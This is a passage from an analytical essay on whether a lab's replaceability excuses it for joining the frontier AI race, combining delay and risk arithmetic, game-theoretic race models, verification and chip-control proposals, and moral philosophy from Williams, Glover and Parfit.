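If a lab that does 20 percent of a field's work stops, and others replace 90 percent of what it was doing, the field loses 2 percent of its effort. Work that would have taken five years then takes 5 ÷ 0.98 = 5.10 years, a delay of about five weeks. If others replace only half, the field runs at 90 percent of its old pace and the work takes 5.56 years, a delay of nearly seven months. With no replacement, the delay would be fifteen months.

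Someone could say "others would have built it anyway" in both the five-week case and the seven-month case, but Premise 2 also requires others to build it almost as soon. Shrinking the delay to about a week would require a substitution rate of 0.98, so the weak form of the argument depends on others replacing almost everything the lab did.

Assuming that progress is proportional to effort probably makes these estimated delays too long. Labs keep their results secret and repeat one another's experiments, so losing one lab may slow the field by less than that lab's share of the effort. If progress grew only with the square root of effort, the delays would roughly halve, to under three weeks and a little over three months. But the estimates are too short if the lab that stops is the one the others copy, because the field then loses ideas as well as effort. How quickly rivals match a leading model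 is therefore important evidence about the true delay.

The same arithmetic works for an individual. Suppose 10,000 equally productive people do this work, one engineer resigns, and others replace half of what she did. She has delayed the system by about two hours. One departure usually doesn't change a company's schedule, but as 80,000 Hours explains, if a thousand departures together have an effect, each has a thousandth of that effect on average. If a full year's delay took one percentage point off the chance of human extinction, her two hours would save about 20,000 lives on average. The real figures may be very different, and she may do more good by staying if her work makes the system safer. But when the stakes are this high, a choice that barely moves the date can still matter a great deal, so being almost completely replaceable is a much weaker excuse than being completely replaceable.

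### A worked example of risk

Someone who makes the strong form of the argument claims that taking part lowers the risk, which calls for a different calculation. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the existing labs carry a 30 percent chance of catastrophe if one of them builds the system first. A more careful lab would carry 15 percent, and if it enters the race it has a 25 percent chance of arriving first. The overall risk with the careful lab in the race is

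0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 15% = 26.25%

The lab's entry has lowered the risk by 3.75 percentage points. If the catastrophe is extinction, that reduction would save about 300 million lives on average, so the strong form of the argument is a serious one when its premises hold.

The calculation so far leaves out any harm from entry. A new lab may make the others hurry, or draw safety researchers away from places where they were doing more good. If this raises every lab's risk by 3.75 points, including the careful lab's own, the gain disappears. In symbols, where p is the careful lab's chance of arriving first, r is the rivals' risk, c is the careful lab's risk and h is the rise in everyone's risk because it entered:

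reduction in risk = p × (r − c) − h

The result depends heavily on the gap between r and c. If the careful lab's true risk is 25 percent, its entry lowers the overall risk only to 28.75 percent, and a rise of 1.25 points in everyone's risk would cancel the benefit.

The two examples are connected because part of h comes from lost time. If the careful lab supplies 20 percent of the effort and others would have replaced half of it, its presence makes the system arrive nearly seven months earlier. Entry then does more harm than good if each lost month is worth more than about 0.56 points of safety. If others would have replaced 90 percent, each lost month would have to be worth about three points, which is much harder to believe. A high substitution rate therefore supports the strong form of the argument as well as the weak one.

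The 26.25 percent figure also assumes that only the first system matters. Suppose the careful lab arrives first and survives its 15 percent risk, but a rival then builds its own system with the same 30 percent risk as before. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 40.5 percent, higher than the 30 percent if the careful lab had stayed out. The strong form therefore works only if arriving first changes what happens afterwards, a step that "better us than them" leaves out. For example, the first system might help defend against later ones, or the first company might shape the rules for everyone else.

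### Why the answer tends to favour building

The people who supply these numbers mostly work for the lab in question, and c is the number they are least able to judge fairly. Suppose four labs are equally likely to arrive first, and each puts its own risk at 15 percent and everyone else's at 30. Each concludes that its participation cuts the overall risk by 3.75 points, so together they claim a reduction of 15 points. But if all four actually carry the same risk, whether 15 or 30 percent, the overall risk is the same with or without any one of them, so no lab's participation reduces it.

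Money is an obvious source of this bias. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who made that move in November 2025, accepts that employees who hold shares may lose a lot if their company puts safety first, above all in a decision like dropping out of the race. He planned to take the equity for the time being, partly because of how much he could donate, and to keep the question under review. An Anthropic employee who replied to him thought that shares hardly affected his own judgement, and that his social environment and a stable, high-status job affected it more. If he is right, giving up shares would leave most of the bias in place. Karnofsky's stake is larger still, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its founders.

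Even if nobody had anything to gain, there would be a bias toward going ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a project that affects everyone and that any one of several people could start alone. Each person wants only what is best for everyone and estimates the project's value with some random error. The project goes ahead if even one estimate is above zero, so the most optimistic person decides for all of them. In their model, the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time, and at least one of four people would do so about 50 percent of the time.

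Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. Similarly, a list of AI lab founders leaves out the people who could have founded a lab but thought it a bad idea. So a founder who is keener than her equally informed peers should take this as evidence that she has overestimated the lab's value. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person ask what the project would be worth if her estimate were the highest. In one version of their model, each of four people acting separately should go ahead only if her own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

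Their reasoning also applies to a project that any one member of a group can spoil. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the member with the lowest opinion of it decides. If a joint pause needed every lab's consent, the lab that valued the pause least would have the same power. Honest mistakes therefore push towards building both when one lab can start the race and when one lab can spoil a pause.

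A defender of the replaceability argument can also use this model, because it makes premise 1, that others would build it, more plausible. With ten potential builders instead of four, the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead is about 82 percent. If one of the ten promises never to build, the chance falls only to 79 percent. With two potential builders, the same promise lowers it from 29 percent to 16. One party's restraint therefore does much more good when few others can build, which was closer to the situation in 2015 than it is now.

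The model oversimplifies the AI industry. Lab founders read the same essays and know one another, so their errors are correlated, and additional founders add less to the danger than the formula implies. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support their advice to defer to the group, since dissenters and whistleblowers who acted alone have often done good. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. But the historical record contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so it is a poor guide to a project that could cause extinction, and the case for deferring to others is strongest when the result can't be undone.

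Finally, people often leave out effects that are hard to measure, which amounts to assuming that they are zero. A new lab with a good reputation may make rules less likely by persuading legislators that responsible people are handling the matter. It also makes AI work respectable to talented people who would otherwise have stayed away. It may also have the opposite effects by publicising the danger. Rivals change their plans in response, and the formula leaves out these reactions unless someone adds them to h.

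### Making rivals safer

The best reply to all this is that a frontier lab can reduce the risk even if somebody else arrives first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky describes three ways. A company can develop cheap safety measures that competitors will copy, such as better filters against attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. It can set off the race to the top that Amodei describes. It can also use its access to powerful models to tell the world what they can do. Karnofsky thinks companies that do not believe in the risks would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He would like progress to be slower, but he thinks losing safety-minded people from the field would be bad on balance.

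This influence adds a term to the formula. If i is the number of points by which the careful lab lowers its rivals' risk, then

reduction in risk = p × (r − c) + (1 − p) × i − h

In the example, the careful lab has a 75 percent chance of losing the race, so lowering its rivals' risk by five percentage points would cut the overall risk by 3.75 points. That equals the whole benefit of the lab's own greater care. If the careful lab's true risk is 25 percent, lowering the rivals' risk by even two points would reduce the overall risk more than the lab's chance of arriving first does.

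This also suggests how a lab that sincerely made the argument would divide its effort. Raising its chance of winning from 25 to 35 percent would cut the overall risk by 1.5 points, and so would lowering its rivals' risk by two points. Safety research that any company can use is therefore an alternative to extending a lead, and it is less likely to make rivals hurry. A smaller lead might reduce the lab's influence, but by Amodei's account would not eliminate it.

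The term i should include only influence that depends on being at the frontier, so it should exclude safety methods that outsiders could have developed. It could be negative if the lab's reassurances led others to take less care. Of the numbers in the formula, i is the hardest to check, and a lab that wants to keep building can always assume a large value.

Stopping can also have influence. In an answer that a reader quoted beneath Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky said that when the evidence about a dangerous model was unclear, whether he paused would depend on what a pause could accomplish. An announcement might create the political will for regulation or lead other companies to stop, or people might laugh and carry on. If a public withdrawal lowered the rivals' risk by 3.75 points, it would do as much good as the careful lab's entry does in the first version of the example. Anthropic's decision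 in November 2026 to delay training its next model as an example to others makes sense only if restraint has some influence, and a company that expects its example to work can't also claim that its restraint changes nothing.

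## Race models and when the belief makes itself true

Whether one lab's restraint can set an example depends on how its rivals respond, which depends on what they expect the lab to do. Game theory studies such choices mathematically, giving each player a payoff for each outcome, a number for how good that outcome is for them. A small change in the payoffs can decide whether a developer's beliefs about its rivals matter at all.

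### Two games

Suppose two labs must each choose between racing and holding back, and both value the outcomes in one of these two ways:

| The lab | Its rival | Lab's payoff in a stag hunt | Lab's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 4 | 4 |
| races | holds back | 3 | 5 |
| races | races | 2 | 2 |
| holds back | races | 0 | 0 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Let p be a lab's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. In the stag hunt, holding back earns the lab 4p on average, and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which requires p to be above two thirds.

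Now suppose each lab thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back. Both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 4 they could have had by holding back. Each then sees the other racing and trusts it even less. Their pessimism is self-fulfilling because it leads both to race. If both had started at 70 percent, they would have held back, and each would have found its trust justified.

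In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing whatever probability p it assigns to its rival holding back. Racing earns an expected 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, while holding back earns 4p, which is always less because p is at most 1.

A developer who says he would stop if the others did is describing a stag hunt, because he prefers joint restraint to winning alone. His decision depends on how likely he thinks the others are to stop. If he would race even if they stopped, he can't give their racing as his reason. Seeing rivals race doesn't show which game they are playing, since labs race both in a prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt without trust.

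Joint restraint is harder to trust with more players. Suppose a lab has four rivals, any one of which can spoil the restraint by racing, and it thinks each is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66 percent, just below the two-thirds threshold, so the lab should race even though it trusts each rival. If the four were instead bound by a single agreement that they would all keep or break together, with the same 90 percent chance of holding, the chance would be well above the threshold and the lab should hold back.

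The threshold also depends on how bad a shared race would be. If the payoff when both race were 1 instead of 2, a lab would need only 50 percent confidence that its rival would hold back to do the same. If it were 0, the same as the payoff for holding back alone, any chance that the rival would also hold back would be enough. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that no team could build a superintelligence safely with modern methods faces no danger from being left behind that he wouldn't also face by racing.

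### When somebody always builds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everybody suffers a disaster.

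A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the safety level that all the teams share and e is the enmity between them. But the team already had a one in n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. Below complete safety,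 more teams or more enmity therefore means less safety.

With a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, which is very little when the lead is narrow.

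More teams generally mean more danger, with one exception. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make a weak and reckless winner less likely. With enmity at 0.5, however, five teams are safer than two only once the chance of disaster has fallen to about 5 percent.

No team can stay out of this race, and somebody always builds the AI, so premise 1 (others would build it) is true by assumption. But if nobody knows anyone's capability, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster in the example from 60 to 50 percent, because the teams compete less fiercely and take more care. Those ten percentage points are an instance of h, the rise in everyone's risk that a lab causes by entering. So premise 1 can be completely true while premise 4, that taking part does not make the race worse, is false.

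A defender of the strong form of the argument would object that the teams in the model all have the same motives and differ only in capability. The objection is fair, because the model leaves out the case where a careful lab takes the place of a careless one. But even in that case, the benefit of the lab's good intentions has to outweigh the pressure it adds to the race.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

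Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two rival states would each gain by pausing work on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, a state that races moves faster than one that pauses, but it accepts a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system if it wins. A state that pauses does not face this risk.

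A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. If either state loses control, both lose C. The result also depends on the gap in capability between the two states and on technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome of the race harder to predict.

In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states with low uncertainty (0.1 on the scale Roussel and colleagues use), a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. Under the formulas, each state's best choice is to race if C is below about 1.6 and to pause if C is above about 8.9, whatever its rival does. Between those values, each state should do what it expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

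The trust a state needs before pausing depends heavily on C. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will pause. That threshold falls to 31 percent at C = 4 and 13 percent at C = 6. Two governments that trust each other equally could therefore make opposite choices if they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

The lower threshold is not very demanding for someone who takes extinction seriously. The scale sets a safe victory for the rival at zero and W at 1, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. Many people would put extinction much lower, but governments may not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials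 who reasoned that way again might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Taken literally, the slogan puts C below zero, which makes racing always best.

The thresholds fall when winning matters less or the winner is harder to predict. If W is 0.7 rather than 1, they drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a less reliable advantage.

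A lead changes the result. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause even if it is certain that the other state will race, and the other state should race even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. The leader should pause because its own system is the main danger and because it would still win 62 percent of the time after pausing. So even if the other state would carry on whatever the leader did, that does not necessarily give the leader a reason to race.

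This result depends on the model's odd assumption that a state that pauses can still win. The "pause" is development with perfect precautions, and it always yields a safe superintelligence if the pausing state comes first. If pausing meant dropping out, the rival would be sure to win and would run the same 15 percent risk. In a winner-takes-all race, the state that stopped would then give up its own chance of winning without reducing the risk, however large C was. This is the weak form of the replaceability argument. The model therefore gives a leader a much stronger reason to slow down and be careful than to stop alone.

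Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, so a mutual pause may be closer than people assume. They cite the open letter of March 2023, opinion polls, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. This is evidence that concern has spread, but a government can sign a declaration without giving up a lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a more recent statement by President Trump, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

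### Changing the numbers one at a time

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and argue that the race is a stag hunt instead. In their opening table, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They first lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. A race leaves less time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it, and it raises several dangers, including nuclear war, misuse by whoever wins, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would deal with only some of these. Safety research would also lose much of its value, since a test that reveals a dangerous model is little use to a developer who can't stop.

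Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They doubt that the winner would gain the "decisive strategic advantage" (enough superiority to dominate everyone else) that supporters of racing expect, because rivals could steal the leading model, sabotage it or stay only slightly behind. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce both the danger of catastrophe and the danger of domination by a rival.

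With those final numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one third likely to do the same. This result depends almost entirely on the last change, which raised the payoff for both holding back from 3 to 5. Before it, racing earned as much as holding back if the rival held back (3 each) and more if the rival raced (1 against 0), so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. The increase assumes that cooperation can succeed, which people who favour racing deny. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, so the one-third threshold is also just an illustration.

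They argue that no rival is certain to race no matter what, because what one side does affects what the other decides. They don't say whether a state should race against such a rival if one existed.

### How talk can start a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised an early version of this worry in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the language of a race from an actual race, and warned that the language itself was risky. For example, politicians in one country say that another country is racing to dominate them, so their government spends more and removes rules that might slow its companies down. The other government, which may have had more modest plans, sees a rival hurrying towards a technology that could overpower it and hurries too, which makes the politicians appear to have been right from the start.

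In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the same danger "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They argued that governments were not yet racing, because they were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies still released many leading models for anyone to download.

In later work Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for evidence that China was racing to superintelligence and found none in public statements, investment or the concentration of resources. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that "US-associated actors" were almost entirely responsible for constructing and promoting the story. They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They also note that the United States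 has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that it is in a race for survival.

The evidence about China is weaker than the evidence about the American story. A racing government might well keep quiet about it, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". Roussel and colleagues mention a counterexample from industry, where the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Leonard Dung co-wrote both of these papers and *Against racing to AGI*, so the three are not independent assessments.

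Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, describes a different mistake. She imagines several cities, each hauling a large wooden horse through its own gates because the others are doing the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city learns nothing about its own horse by seeing a neighbour haul one in. The cities may be right about their neighbours and still be wrong to copy them, because they have misjudged the prize.

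A race can start because people underestimate their rivals' willingness to stop or overestimate what winning would bring. Reassurance from the rival helps only in the first case. A government that expects great benefits from winning will keep racing even when its rivals have stopped, and it would need evidence about the danger to change its mind.

### The case that incentives would do it anyway

Critics of the self-fulfilment thesis say that companies and states would race whatever anyone said, because racing is in their interest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models in detail how this could work for companies. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is likely to win more of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at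 any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

The model covers the period between an AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs take 18 months to get through it. A common rule that held them to the pace best for them jointly would extend it to 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would be 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule.

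Gan separates two reasons for the difference. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 8.3 points. A lab that was impatient and ignored other labs' losses, but was not racing for the prize, would refuse a delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.75 points. The contest for the prize must therefore account for the rest of the difference.

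This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, since a lab gains from speed even when it trusts its rivals. If one lab slowed to the cooperative pace alone, the other two would slow only part of the way. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which matters for the 2026 dispute about stopping alone. But it still achieves something. The weak form of the argument requires rivals to take up all the work that a careful lab leaves undone, and in this model they take up only part of it.

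The model can't show that the real prize is strong enough to cause such a race, because Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an AI Futures Project scenario and presents them as illustrations. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces the race he assumed. If the chance is 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap in risk when it is done before removing labs' neglect of each other's losses. It closes less when done second, and the average over the two orders is 44 percent.

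Still, a change in language probably wouldn't remove the commercial incentive. A better model wins customers at once, so racing alone is plausibly worth 5 to a company. The contest between the United States and China is more plausibly a stag hunt. Neither government would get such an immediate reward, both would suffer from a loss of control, and each can see only part of what the other is doing. The fear that China won't pause may therefore be self-fulfilling even if competition among American labs is not.

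A developer can find out whether its rivals would pause by offering a conditional pause, which starts only if others join. In either game, it loses nothing by making the offer until they accept. Pausing first risks a loss, though perhaps not a large one. Suppose the stag hunt lasts ten rounds and both sides are racing. A side that holds back for one round loses 2. If its rival then joins in, both gain 2 in each of the remaining nine rounds, or 18 each. Going first is worthwhile if the chance that the rival joins is better than one in nine, provided that one lost round doesn't decide the race. Developers can estimate that chance from how rivals have reacted to real pauses, instead of assuming that it is zero.

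### Law, inspection and chips

A law can change the payoffs directly by penalizing any lab that races in the prisoner's dilemma. A penalty above 1 turns the game into a stag hunt, because racing alone then has a lower payoff than holding back together. With a penalty of 1.5, a lab should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival does. These thresholds apply to the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a penalty of 3 counts as only 1.5 if half of offenders are caught.

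The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not meet this standard. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it and agreed to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much from hurrying as before. In his model, requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

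Gan finds that sharing everything would work better. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the cooperative pace. He treats this as an ideal case because real companies publish late and withhold a lot, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Verification, or checking whether each side is keeping an agreement, matters more between states because governments can't fine one another. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do this kind of checking inside companies. In a stag hunt, verification may be enough, since each side wants to hold back once it knows that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification alone doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, but it can leave a cheater worse off if the agreement lasts long enough.

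Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma arrive every month for a year, and each side starts racing as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated. A side that cheats gets 5 a month until its rival finds out and 2 a month after that. If both keep the agreement, each gets 4 a month. Cheating from the start gives a higher total only if it stays hidden for more than eight of the twelve months, so even fairly slow inspectors could deter it. Inspectors would have to be much faster if a few months of secret work were enough to win outright, because the rival would then have no chance to respond. Both sides would also be tempted to cheat near the end of the agreement.

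Inspection has a drawback if Armstrong and colleagues are right that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that points the other way. In their model, two firms that share the risk of disaster choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't make agreements, so information can only help them compete. Firms trying to keep a shared pace need to know when somebody has broken it. Inspectors might limit the danger by reporting whether a lab is complying without revealing how strong its models are. *Against racing to AGI* describes this as a central research problem, since many checks would expose secrets.

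Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could instead deter each other from racing, through an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would be ready to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to reach superintelligence, first with covert operations and cyberattacks, and with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about the idea. The threat deters only governments that already believe their rivals would carry it out, and if cyberattacks stopped working, the remaining option would be to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons.

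Controls on chips are probably the most practical way to enforce a joint limit, partly because large data centres are relatively easy for inspectors to find. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the heads of AI companies are mistaken to think that nobody can defuse the race. If nobody in the world could get huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, he said, the race could not continue at anything like its current pace. Such a limit would weaken premise 1, because a lab that stopped could be fairly sure that no one else could take its place.

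Export controls that restrict only one side have a different effect because they widen the gap between the states. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, moving from parity to the 88 percent lead lowers the cost of catastrophe at which the leader should pause alone from about 8.9 to about 1.4. But it raises the cost at which both states would keep to a mutual pause from about 1.6 to about 3.6, because the weaker state has more to gain by racing while the leader waits. Amodei's plan to hold China back so that democracies have time to be careful fits the first result, but it may also make China less willing to join them in a pause.

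An agreement can rely on counting chips only as long as advanced AI requires large numbers of them. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. After that, inspectors could no longer count chips to tell who was holding back.

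## Whether being replaceable excuses taking part

Even if a developer is right that others would build the same system almost as soon without her, she might still be wrong to build it. Philosophers debated this problem, mostly about weapons, long before there were AI companies. They asked whether taking part makes the outcome worse, whether a person who takes part shares responsibility for the outcome, and whether someone may do a bad thing to prevent a worse one. These questions can have different answers. For example, a man who joins nine others in beating someone to death shares responsibility for the death, even if the victim would have died without him.

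### George's job

The best-known case comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just qualified as a chemist. His health is poor and he can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older colleague offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The colleague admits that he is offering George the job partly because the other chemist alarms him.

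This is almost exactly the strong form of the replaceability argument, the claim that refusing makes things worse. Williams used it against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever has the best overall results. A utilitarian has to say that George should obviously take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that could be the right answer.

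Williams's principle is that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for the other chemist's work, if he could have prevented it, as he is for his own. Williams also thought that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity by requiring them to drop their deepest commitments whenever other people's plans change which act would have the best results.

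The strongest objection is that George's integrity may harm other people. If he refuses the job and the zealous chemist finishes a weapon two years sooner, its victims are no better off for George's clean conscience. Williams replied to a weaker version of this objection, which treats George's reluctance as squeamishness. He said that such feelings express a moral judgement, so nobody should weigh them as mere discomfort. That is a good answer, but it doesn't address the harm to the victims. Williams did not claim that integrity always comes first. In his companion case, Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and Williams thought he probably should.

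George's position is better than an AI developer's in one respect, because he would reduce the harm by working on weapons less enthusiastically than his rival. A careful frontier lab is supposed to reduce the harm by building the dangerous technology at least as well as its rivals, since a lab that held back would lose its place at the frontier and the influence that comes with it.

### Beans, bullets and poison

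In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover published "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a paper about excuses that sound feeble even though it is hard to say what is wrong with them. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. They later feel uneasy, so on their next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

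Glover answers with the principle of divisibility. When harm is a matter of degree and it takes a hundred acts to make a noticeable difference, each act causes a hundredth of the harm. An engineer who is one of 10,000 therefore can't excuse herself by saying her part is too small to matter.

The principle is harder to defend when someone else would take your place. Suppose a spare bandit waits outside the village, ready to replace anyone who leaves. A bandit who leaves no longer saves the villagers a single bean, yet under the principle he is still to blame for a hundredth of the theft if he stays. Someone who thinks that only results matter will ask why he is to blame. Glover looked for much of the answer in side effects, such as the influence of one refusal on other people, who may then influence others. He also discussed Solzhenitsyn's idea, roughly, that lies may rule the world but not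 through me. Glover worried that a person who refuses only for that reason cares too much about his own purity.

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit found a different fault with dividing up credit or blame. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. I could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take my place, and I could save ten other people by going elsewhere. If I count my share of the miners, I save 25 lives by joining the rescue and only ten by going elsewhere. But if I go elsewhere, all 110 people live. Parfit's reasoning is the same as MacAskill's about Sophie, and it is clearly right here.

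Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither has made him worse off, since he would have died anyway, but it is absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit holds responsible the smallest group of people who could have spared the victim by all acting differently.

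By this standard, if three labs each build a system that would have caused the same catastrophe on its own, they cause it together. None of them is innocent just because the others would have caused it anyway.

Another of Parfit's cases is more favorable to the reluctant developer. X gives a man a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Y does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thought that Y acts as he should and that X alone is responsible for the harm, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him.

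A lab that builds only because a careless rival is building may be in Y's position by Parfit's definition, if it really would have stopped had the rival stopped. But if the rival is also building only because the lab is, then either could prevent the catastrophe alone by visibly stopping, because the other would stop too. In that case neither can use the excuse. To be in Y's position, a lab needs at least one rival that would carry on whatever the lab did.

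The main objection to Parfit's principle, which Frank Jackson pressed, is that a group can act wrongly even though no member does. If Y's bullet will hit the man whatever X does, X can't help him by holding his fire. Parfit convincingly explains who is to blame, but it is less clear that he gives X a reason to act differently. His definition also leaves unclear how many people belong in the group. Investors and paying customers also help a lab build its systems, and they too could all have acted differently.

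The weak form of the argument can therefore be true of AI without clearing anyone of blame, because a completely replaceable lab still helps to cause the result. The estimates of delay also suggest that complete replacement is rare, so a lab will usually have the ordinary reason for stopping as well, which is that it would make some difference.

### Choosing the lesser evil

A developer who uses the strong form claims to improve the outcome by doing something she would otherwise think wrong. Most people reject some acts of this kind. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, even though four more people would live.

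Defenders of the strong form have a good reply. The surgeon's victim would have lived if the surgeon had left him alone, but the captive whom Jim shoots would have died anyway. In the earlier example, a careful lab's entry cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 percent to 26.25 for the same people, so the lab did not endanger one group to protect another. If the numbers are right, this is a much better defence than saying that somebody else would have done it.

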